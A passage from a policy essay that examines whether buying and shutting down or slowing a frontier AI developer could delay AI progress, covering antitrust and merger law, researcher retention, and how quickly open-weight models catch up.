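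Buying a developer has one legal advantage over making an agreement with it. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one actor under section 1, so they can't conspire. Someone who owned both Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore order both to slow down, while the two companies could not safely agree to do so under separate owners. The owner would first have to make both purchases without violating section 7. That would be hard even for a philanthropist, who would become a competitor of OpenAI by buying Anthropic.

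Closing Anthropic before bidding for OpenAI would technically remove the overlap, but a judge would probably treat the purchases as parts of one plan.

### A philanthropist with no AI business

The philanthropist's best argument, shown in the third row of the table, is that the same five developers are competing for the same customers on the day of the purchase, and only one owner has changed. Modern merger cases nearly always involve competitors, likely future competitors, or a company and its supplier or customer. Competition law also generally leaves owners free to close a business.

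But section 7 doesn't mention overlap. Legality depends on the effect of the acquisition, and one paragraph also covers the effect of using the shares "by the voting or granting of proxies or otherwise". An exception protects people who buy shares "solely for investment", but they lose it if they vote those shares to bring about a substantial loss of competition. A philanthropist who used their votes to close the country's leading AI developer would struggle to claim this exception.

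The Supreme Court has applied section 7 to a buyer that didn't compete with its target. In 1967 it upheld an order making Procter & Gamble, which sold no bleach, give up the bleach company Clorox. The case only partly helps the government, because the Court's two concerns wouldn't apply to a charity. The Court thought Procter & Gamble would otherwise have entered the bleach market as a competitor, and it worried that the company's huge advertising budget would scare off smaller companies.

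The case would probably depend on whether the purchase or the later decision to close the company causes the loss of competition. If the buyer has announced the closure in advance, separating the two looks artificial. The separation is much more convincing if the buyer hasn't decided whether to close the company when it buys it, then closes it two years later after an alarming test result. A buyer that is honest about its purpose therefore runs a greater legal risk, much as Terry Tempest Williams did by saying publicly that she would not drill for oil.

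The philanthropist's legal form could also matter. The Act covers share purchases by any person engaged in commerce or affecting it, but it covers asset purchases only by those "subject to the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission", and the FTC's founding law mostly excludes nonprofits. In hospital cases, a federal court in Virginia concluded in 1989 that section 7 therefore did not cover nonprofits buying assets, but a federal appeals court in Atlanta decided in 1991 that it did. A charity that bought Anthropic's weights, contracts and research records instead of its shares could argue that section 7 does not apply. It would still have to comply with the Sherman Act, and a contract to buy a company in order to close it could be an unreasonable restraint under section 1.

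Lawyers also disagree about owners who hold shares in several competitors. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2016 that large investment funds can break section 7 by holding such shares, because a fund that owns part of every airline gains when the airlines compete less. Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld, both at New York University, think the law should leave ordinary passive funds alone.

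This dispute matters here because some of the largest new charitable fortunes consist of Anthropic shares. A charity that held $50 billion of them and closed OpenAI would make its own investment more valuable. Its lawyers could not say that it had no interest in the market, and would have to argue that its motive was safety rather than profit.

The government would have a reasonable case against a philanthropist who announced a closure, although it would rely more on the wording of the statute than on recent precedent. Its case against throttling would be weaker, because a developer whose models improve slowly is still competing. The government would have to prove both that the owner intended to hold the developer back and that customers would lose substantially as a result.

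### The government

Federal purchases do not require premerger notification. The U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, part of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, exempts transfers to or from a federal agency or a state. FTC staff have applied this exemption to a commission that guaranteed student loans, when it bought from one company and when it sold to another.

The other laws would probably not apply either. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the US Postal Service under the Sherman Act, because it is part of the federal government. A federal agency that bought an AI developer could make the same argument.

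A president who wanted to buy OpenAI would also face little resistance from antitrust enforcers, because the president would control both agencies that might object. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes a Supreme Court decision that weakened the FTC's independence and left it answering to the White House as much as the Justice Department does. If the president opposed slowing down, the White House could have both agencies closely scrutinize a philanthropist's deal.

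### Is safety a defence?

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges kill people.

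The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought an industry too dangerous for it should ask Congress for an exception. The Court added that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can hurt people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would leave the law with little effect.

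The argument for buying and closing an AI developer is that competition makes developers careless and the public would be safer with less of it. The engineers lost with a very similar argument. Their case was about an agreement, but the Court had already said much the same about mergers. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), it ruled that a merger that substantially lessens competition is illegal even if its overall social and economic effects would be good.

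Neither decision forbids safety measures as such. Competitors can set a technical standard, for example, if it helps customers compare or trust products. A narrow safety agreement might be allowed for the same reason. But it is difficult to argue that closing a company improves competition.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, which collects competition-law experts' views on whether AI developers need an exemption to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar the agencies from weighing safety against competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do it. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out.

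Officials are suspicious for similar reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics outside government agree, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

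The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower proposal before Congress, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would let AI developers share information about threats. An exemption for sharing information would not cover buying a competitor.

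Safety arguments could still help a buyer informally, because the agencies choose which deals to challenge. Officials who privately thought a closure was wise could let the 30-day waiting period run out. Even then, states, customers and competitors can bring their own cases.

### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Since 2024, large technology firms have used "reverse acquihires", in which they hire a start-up's staff and license its technology, to get much of what a purchase would give them without a merger review. The template was Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up that investors had valued at $4 billion. In March 2024, nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees resigned and joined Microsoft. Microsoft then paid the remaining company $620 million to license its technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, and neither company notified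 the government of the deal.

Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* lists similar deals that Amazon, Google and Meta made over the next 18 months. Google, for example, paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal that brought back Shazeer and De Freitas. The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal in 2024 but had published no findings by May 2026.

Nvidia's deal with Groq is much larger. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, and Groq had designed a competing chip for running finished models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, which let Groq continue to license it to others. Nvidia also hired several Groq executives, including the founder. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. Kazimirov, writing for the competition policy website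 ProMarket, cites reports of $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation a few months earlier. Kazimirov thinks this deal deserves more concern than the earlier ones because Groq was a growing company that competed directly with Nvidia.

According to Reuters, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. The department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. A fine might matter little to Nvidia, because the maximum penalty for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day. Nine months of delay would cost about $14 million, less than a thousandth of the deal's price.

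Nvidia's defence is that Groq still exists and can license its chips to anyone, and that engineers may change jobs. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the test in competition law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The agencies would have to prove that an ordinary licence and ordinary hiring together amounted to a merger.

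Fridman thinks they can. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of assets, and Fridman argues that a start-up's know-how is an asset even when it exists only in its employees' heads. The agencies already treat know-how as an asset when they make a merging company sell part of its business. Their orders often list it among the things to hand over, and one order included the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell know-how, another can acquire it.

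The FTC also has rules against deals designed to avoid notification. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle charges that they had designed the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary this way. Toshiba had sold the voting shares to a third company for $900 and a single non-voting share to Canon for $6 billion.

Fridman wants the agencies to require notification based on the price, the number of people who move and whether the start-up abandons its old business. But companies are supposed to compete for staff, and a rule that made group hiring risky could hold down pay. Fridman replies that notification only gives officials time to look at a deal, and that they could approve the harmless ones. Kazimirov objects on more practical grounds that the agencies can't get a court order to stop people from changing jobs.

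These deals come closer to shelving than their structure suggests. Kazimirov says that Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, Amazon's target, all switched from building large language models to developing applications after their 2024 deals. But the employees went to work on AI for larger companies with more compute. No agency had reviewed the deals beforehand.

A philanthropist could copy the structure by hiring a developer's researchers and giving them other work. But Anthropic is far bigger than Inflection was, and it would still have its weights, its customers and about $250 billion to spend on replacements. Losing people might drive some customers away. Google and OpenAI stopped using the data company Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive, according to *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026). However, they left because they feared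 that Meta would see their secrets, and customers would not have that fear about a philanthropist.

### Reversing a purchase afterwards

Questcor's purchase of Synacthen shows that the government can challenge a killer acquisition years later. The FTC and five states accused the company of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The case ended in January 2017 with a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the purchase was legal. Questcor's new owner, Mallinckrodt, paid the $100 million and had to license an FTC-approved company to develop Synacthen for infantile spasms and a kidney disorder. Marathon Pharmaceuticals took the licence. Retrophin, the losing bidder, had sued separately and received $15.5 million in 2015.

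This was a mild punishment, since the $100 million was about seven weeks of Acthar's 2013 revenue. It also did little to restore competition. The first rival ACTH drug did not reach American patients until 2022, more than eight years after the purchase, and it was another drug made from pig glands, not Synacthen.

Slow courts would help a buyer who only wants delay, but the remedy could work against that goal. A court could order the buyer to license the shelved developer's weights and methods to a competitor, as Mallinckrodt had to license Synacthen. That would give the developer's most advanced work to a company that wants to continue it. Erasing the weights in advance would prevent this, but an owner who did so during an investigation could face penalties for destroying evidence.

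The FTC's case against Meta shows how hard it is for a regulator to undo a purchase years later. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC allowed both deals. In 2020 the FTC sued under the ban on monopolisation and asked the court to make the company sell both apps. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. The agency had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, and Boasberg found that Meta did not, largely because people now spent so much time on TikTok and YouTube.

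Kazimirov concludes that a challenge to a young company's sale can be too speculative at first and too late afterwards. AI changes faster than social media did, so the government would have even less time to act. A court could have ordered Meta to sell Instagram, which was still running, but a developer shut down three years earlier would have no staff or customers, and its models would be out of date. The agencies know this and would try hard to stop the purchase before it was completed.

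### Europe and Britain

The European Commission decides which mergers to review mainly by the companies' turnover. Its main test requires at least two of the merging companies to have sales of more than €250 million each in the European Union. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) argues that such tests underestimate fast-growing companies. The Commission did not review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, and it has reviewed fewer than 2% of Google's more than 250 acquisitions.

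A charity with no European sales could buy Anthropic for $2.8 trillion without meeting the two-company test, while a purchase by Google would almost certainly meet it.

The Commission tried to cover small deals by accepting cases from member states that had no power to review the deals themselves. The EU's highest court ended this practice in 2024. Some member states do have the power to review small deals, and they can still refer them to the Commission. Italy did so that year with Nvidia's purchase of the software start-up Run:ai, which the Commission approved. Germany and Austria also review some deals because of their price, even when the target has few sales.

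Britain's rules are better suited to reviewing a purchase by an unusual buyer. The Competition and Markets Authority can investigate any purchase of a company with more than £100 million of British turnover, whoever the buyer is. Since January 2025 it can also review purchases by companies with a large British market share even if the target sells nothing similar, a change aimed partly at killer acquisitions. In 2024 the authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

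Britain also lets ministers put another public interest ahead of competition, which American courts refuse to do. Ministers can intervene in a merger on grounds that Parliament has approved, such as national security. In 2008 they added the stability of the financial system to these grounds so that Lloyds TSB could rescue the bank HBOS despite the competition authority's concerns. They could add AI safety in the same way, but this would help little with buying an American developer, because British approval does not bind American courts.

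### Foreign buyers

A foreign buyer would also need to satisfy the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. It can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology. The president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the chip designer Qualcomm. The government worried, among other things, that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let Chinese companies take the lead in 5G mobile technology.

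A foreign philanthropist who proposed to close Anthropic would be deliberately threatening something very similar. The committee has no power over a purely American buyer, but it might review a purchase by a charity that raised part of the money abroad if the foreign donors gained influence over the developer.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to British as well as foreign buyers. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work in Britain must get government approval first, regardless of the company's turnover. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British charity would need approval to buy it even if Alphabet were willing to sell.

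## Would the researchers stop, or take their work elsewhere?

Most of the researchers would probably take their work elsewhere unless the buyer paid them to stop. The buyer can't prevent them from resigning, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, bans contracts that would keep employees from joining a competitor. Paying the researchers not to do competing work would cost very little compared with buying the company, but the most important ones could refuse the money.

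### Hiring people to keep them from competitors

Firms sometimes hire people they have little use for so that competitors can't hire them. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, call this talent hoarding: employing a group of workers who would be more productive elsewhere. They point out that buying a company gives the buyer no property rights over its workers. A firm that buys a patent it can't use well can license it to a competitor who can, and both gain, but a firm that hires people it can't use well can at most try to stop them from leaving.

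In their model, either of two competing firms can buy a start-up from an unrelated market and put its staff to work on the firm's own products. Each firm knows how well the staff would suit it, but not how well they would suit its rival. The firm that discovers the start-up first makes an offer, and the other gets a chance to buy only if the first doesn't.

Suppose each firm earns $100 million and the start-up is worth $20 million on its own. Hiring the staff would raise a well-suited firm's profit to $130 million and cut its competitor's to $70 million. A badly suited firm's profit would rise to only $110 million, so it would lose $10 million overall by paying $20 million for the start-up. But it would lose $30 million if the competitor turned out to be well suited and bought the start-up instead. If *λ* is the chance of that, the badly suited firm gains by buying when

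*λ* × $30 million ≥ $10 million

which means whenever the chance is at least one in three. The start-up was never a competitor, yet the purchase takes its staff away from the work they do best.

Benkert and colleagues find less hoarding when both firms bid at once, when neither knows who found the start-up first, and when the start-up can bargain for a large share of the gains. Hoarding also disappears when the number of competitors is very large. In one of their examples, though, three firms hoard more than two, because a third firm makes it more likely that someone would use the staff well. A minority stake can achieve some of what hoarding does if it includes the power to block a sale to a competitor, but it would not stop anyone from resigning.

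Leading AI researchers are well known, and several rich companies would bid for them at once. Developers that hired them after a closure would mostly want to use them under the model's conditions, so a buyer hoping to slow AI down can't rely on competitors to underuse the researchers it lets go.

### Where people go after a purchase

Cunningham and colleagues tracked acquired drug companies' projects and their inventors, defined as anyone who had filed a patent in the five years before the purchase. Only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer.

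| Inventors | Patents each, five years before | Patents each, five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the buyer (22%) | 4.57 | 3.16 | −31% |
| Moved to other firms (78%) | 4.36 | 4.09 | −6% |
| Both groups together | 4.40 | 3.88 | −12% |

The last row is a weighted average of the other two. Patenting fell most among inventors who moved to the buyer, but so few moved that overall patenting fell by only about an eighth. Some of that fall might have happened without the acquisitions, since the table does not include inventors at companies that were not acquired for comparison. The researchers also could not tell which inventors had worked on the projects that ended. When the acquired company had only one drug, an even larger share of inventors left, though this sample was quite small.

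*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* covers 15,318 inventors in 1,375 acquisitions and compares those whose companies had already been bought with those whose companies would be bought later. In the five years after a purchase, the share of inventors who left rose by 13.5 percentage points, and the share who stopped patenting altogether rose by 6.3 points. Patenting weighted by later citations fell by 35%, with no clear sign of recovery.

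This is the best evidence that a purchase can slow researchers down even if the buyer doesn't want it to. Breaking up a team seems to delay its members' work wherever they end up. But the inventors who stayed and did well mostly worked in the buyer's field, while those who had nothing in common with the buyer were more likely to leave. A charity that does no AI research would have nothing in common with any of the researchers, so they may be more likely to leave too.

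Ordinary employees leave too. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US census records to study 230,000 employees of 3,700 acquired high-tech start-ups, excluding founders. It compared them with people of similar age and pay who had joined the same buyer in the same year by applying for a job. Within a year, 34% of the acquired employees had left, against 12% of the ordinary hires. Kim attributes the difference to acquired employees not having chosen their new employer. The difference shrank over the following two years, presumably because the people who disliked the new employer had already gone.

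The best-paid quarter of acquired staff were especially likely to leave, but only from about the second year. Kim suspects they were waiting for their shares, which employees of acquired start-ups typically receive in stages over three or four years, with none until the end of the first. This suggests that deferred pay can keep people for a while, including the most valuable.

*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) found a smaller difference where the founders stayed and the buyer kept the start-up separate from the rest of its business. An owner could meet both conditions while throttling a developer, but neither after closing it.

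The pharmaceutical company Lilly bought Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company, in 1986. Most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left, and many former employees started companies nearby. Some of these competed directly with Lilly, according to Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024). Lilly had wanted to build up Hybritech's business. A buyer that announced it was shutting the business down would give employees a much stronger reason to leave.

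### OpenAI in November 2023

Nobody has bought and closed a frontier developer, but for five days in November 2023 OpenAI's employees believed their company might collapse. On Friday 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it would hire both men to run a new AI research group.

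OpenAI's employees wrote to the board demanding that it resign and bring Altman back, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft if it didn't. Their letter also accused the directors of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Microsoft said it had a job for everyone at the same pay.

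Late that Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The four had full legal authority to dismiss him and, as far as anyone has shown, to let the company fail, but that authority was of little use once nearly all the staff were ready to leave together.

No one can know how many would have gone to Microsoft. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and some people may have signed because their colleagues did. The employees also had a financial motive, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A buyer who paid a good price for everyone's shares would remove this reason to rebel, but would also make many of the staff rich enough to resign without worrying about their next salary.

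The researchers could have resumed their work quickly at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. At most other employers, they would have had to spend time rebuilding more of their work.

### Starting again with a new company

Researchers who leave can start their own companies instead of joining an established competitor. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic (Lercher, 2026, *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse*), and others have since started companies of their own. The figures for the three newest companies in the table come from *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026), *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), and *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

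| Company | Where leading founders had worked | Started | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | $141 billion before it listed its shares in November 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | June 2024 | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | 2024 | More than $2 billion by October 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | February 2025 | About $2 billion in July 2025 |
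| Mirendil | Google DeepMind | June 2026 | $1.2 billion by November 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion by December 2026 |
| Emulate | Google DeepMind | By September 2026 | In talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million |

People leaving a closed developer could expect to have a well-funded new company within months. Discovery Loop had 43 people when it announced its funding. Its chief executive, Dean, who was previously Google's chief scientist, wrote that it received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch. Investors gave Mirendil $1 billion five months after its first $200 million, although $1 billion is a small fraction of what the largest developers spend on compute.

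When researchers leave to start a company, their old employer sometimes invests in it. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil. A buyer that closed a developer wouldn't fund the researchers who left, but Google and others could.

Some researchers who leave AI developers move into other work. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work, raised $215 million for an automated laboratory that does chemistry for drug companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was seeking $200 million for a drug-discovery company that did not yet have a name or a product (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). A safety-minded buyer could encourage such moves by investing in these kinds of companies, because researchers might find it easier to give up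 building frontier models if they had another ambitious project to go to.

### What a contract can do

A buyer could ask researchers to sign non-compete clauses, promising not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also declared them void when signed in another state, although courts elsewhere may disagree.

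California makes an exception for people who sell a business. An owner who sells all of their shares can make a binding promise to the buyer not to start or join a similar business in the area where the company operated. Otherwise the seller could take the buyer's money and then win back the customers. This exception could cover Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each own roughly 1.3% of the company. In 1992 a California appeal court enforced such a promise against a senior manager who had sold 3% of a company. A court would be much less certain to enforce one against a researcher who owned a tiny fraction of 1%, because judges check whether the share sale is only an excuse to restrict an employee.

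Under the exception, the seller's promise also lasts only as long as the buyer "carries on a like business" in the same area. An owner who shut Anthropic down would no longer be running an AI business, so the founders could argue that they were free to start another. Throttling would avoid this problem, since the company would still be selling AI models.

British law gives employers more power to restrict departing staff. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-compete clauses lasting up to a year, while continuing to pay them. British courts enforce such a clause only if it is no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, which would again be hard to show if the owner had closed the business. A long notice period is safer for the employer, because someone on garden leave (serving notice at home on full pay)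 is still an employee and can't start work for a competitor until the notice period ends.

If researchers left to continue their work elsewhere, the buyer could not prevent it by asking other developers not to hire them. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff are generally illegal in the United States. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a lawsuit over such agreements for $415 million.

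The buyer's remaining option is to pay the researchers to stay. Even in California, an employer can forbid its current staff to work for a competitor. The buyer could therefore keep the researchers on the payroll, give them harmless work or none, and promise a large bonus to everyone still employed on a certain date. The researchers could resign at any time and lose only the money they had not yet earned.

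### Paying 2,000 researchers for two years

Suppose the buyer wants to keep 2,000 researchers off rival work for two years, and offers them these invented but plausible salaries.

| Researchers | Pay each, per year | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 leaders | $20 million | $2.0 billion |
| 450 senior researchers | $3 million | $2.7 billion |
| 1,500 others | $1 million | $3.0 billion |
| All 2,000 | | $7.7 billion |

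This is less than 0.3% of Anthropic's $2.8 trillion price. Competitors would probably bid more for the leaders. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. If each of the 50 leaders cost $100 million a year, the total would rise to $15.7 billion, still small next to the price of the company.

The payments could also add delay at a relatively low cost. In the earlier example, closing the leader delays the capability by four months if its nearest competitor hires its best people, and by six if it doesn't. A $2.8 trillion purchase for four months of delay costs $700 billion per month of delay. If the $7.7 billion stopped the competitor from hiring anyone useful, it would add the other two months for less than $4 billion each. The payments would achieve much less without the purchase, because the developer would keep its weights and methods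 and could hire replacements.

The weakness is that researchers can refuse. If nine in ten accepted, 200 would still be available, more than four times as many as Discovery Loop had in December 2026. Those who already had doubts about AI would accept first, and those most determined to build it would be most likely to turn the money down. Each acceptance would also leave fewer researchers to hire, so competitors would offer the rest more, which is the same hold-out problem that arises when buying companies.

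High salaries would attract others to train as replacements for those who stopped. But replacing experienced researchers takes years, and after two years much of what the leavers knew would be out of date.

### Paying people to change their minds

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 post, proposed paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. These payments would total about $1 billion, and anyone who produced a solution that specialists couldn't fault would get another $100 million. The post predicted that nearly everyone would fail, and the proposal was meant to convince them through that failure that the problem was hard.

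Some readers liked the idea of paying people to learn from the work rather than to produce results. Others doubted the lesson would be so clear. Specialists can't agree on what would count as a solution, so a researcher might take the money, submit a bad idea and come away convinced it was good. One reader suggested appointing judges whom the researchers could consult throughout, and starting with the 50 most influential people. Another objected to the cost and proposed a trial with one to five people.

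The objection most relevant to a purchase was that losing top researchers for three months would wreck their employers' plans. Most employment contracts don't allow such a long absence, and managers might threaten to dismiss anyone who accepted. Readers suggested spreading the absences over two years or arranging them with the companies, and one asked whether a large donor could buy some of the big AI developers.

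An owner could assign all its researchers to safety work for as long as it liked. This would probably do more to keep them from leaving than paying them to do nothing. The effect might also outlast the payments, since researchers who have come to think capabilities work is dangerous may not go back to it when the money stops.

Some staff would probably be receptive, since more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". But that statement was about an industry-wide slowdown, and many signatories might object to closing their own employer while competitors continued. Readers of the 2022 post also pointed out that some well-known sceptics had heard the safety arguments for years without changing their minds.

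### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that progress depends on a few thousand people, which is becoming less true. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents worked to improve the company's models and systems. It quotes Dean saying the company is "at least 10x as productive per person" as what he had seen elsewhere.

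AI that can do research makes researchers who leave less important to a large competitor but more important to a start-up. If Google's own models can do much of what a new researcher would do, hiring fifty people from Anthropic saves Google less time. But if AI lets each person do ten times as much, the 200 who refused the buyer's money could do work at a start-up that once needed 2,000 people.

Researchers who left would need chips and a strong model to continue their work elsewhere. Closing the leading developer would take away its models, but they could still use other companies' models that were only months behind, or an open-weight model that nobody could withdraw. Chips would be harder to get. As AI does more of the research, the buyer's payments to staff would achieve less, and the delay would depend more on who ended up with the closed developer's compute.

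## Could the developer's knowledge be contained?

A buyer could contain some of a developer's knowledge, but probably not for long. It could withhold the model weights and stop new papers, but it couldn't take back published methods or stop competitors from working out the secret ones themselves. The best open-weight models can now do what the leading companies' public models could do roughly three to eight months earlier.

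### Four kinds of knowledge

Knowledge is easier to contain in the drug industry than in AI because a patent covers a specific molecule for up to 20 years. Competitors can look for another molecule that works the same way, as several firms did with cholesterol-lowering statins, but each new one needs years of trials. An AI developer's knowledge takes several forms, which spread at very different speeds.

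Published methods spread as soon as people read them. Buying Google after it had described the transformer, for example, would not have stopped OpenAI from using the design. A purchase only stops the developer from publishing more, which would achieve little at a company that already keeps its best methods secret.

Trade secrets include unpublished training methods and the record of which experiments failed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three ways these secrets get out: researchers gossip, researchers change jobs, and competitors reconstruct methods from public hints. This usually takes months. Even a company that learned every secret on the day a model came out would have to train its own model, which might take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on compute for experiments than on their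 final training runs, so learning from others clearly doesn't spare them all the trial and error.

Copying model weights takes hours at most, but someone has to release or steal them first. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum.

The knowledge that something is possible spreads fastest, because an announcement is enough to convey it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has done something, others know that the effort is worthwhile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers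 had reasoning models of their own within months, some using several times less compute.

If a buyer explains that it closed a developer because the developer's model could break into banks, every other developer learns that such a model is possible. This could encourage competitors to build one, even if the buyer meant to make them cautious.

### How quickly others catch up

The newest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts how many days before each open-weight model's release a public closed model had first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

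Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with a method that allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas, including software and mathematics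 (CAISI, 2026), and later published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer result on hacking.

| Source | Published | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
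| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches American models that are about two months old. CAISI found a gap of eight months, but it included non-public tests, which nobody could have prepared a model for. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate of four months may be too low. The gap isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months from 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's figure for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

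All these comparisons use publicly available models. A developer may have had the same ability in private for months, which would make the true gap longer. The comparisons also cover only past releases, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7.

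The gap reflects these models' developers' own discoveries as well as leakage. They would have made some of the same progress if the leading company had never existed.

### Learning from a model's answers

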